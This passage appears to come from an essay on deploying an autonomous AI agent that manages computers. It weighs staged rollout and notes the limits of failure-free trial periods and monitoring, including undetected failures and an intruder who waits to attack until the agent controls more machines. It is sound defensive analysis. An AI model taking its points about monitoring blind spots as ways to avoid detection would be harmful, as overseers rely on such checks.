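In a staged deployment, the agent might first recommend actions for staff to carry out. It could then act alone on a few unimportant machines, and on more machines later. Staged deployment is the best of the three for finding problems with users and timing, because staff will complain about disruptions that nobody had thought to measure. It also lets the owners stop before the damage is large.

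Staged deployment is much less likely to reveal rare failures. If the agent runs for 90 days without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3.3% per day, which is consistent with around 12 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the owners would notice a failure, but a stolen file or a silenced sensor may leave no sign. Even good monitoring can't help if an intruder sees that the agent controls only a few unimportant machines and waits to attack until the agent controls the rest.
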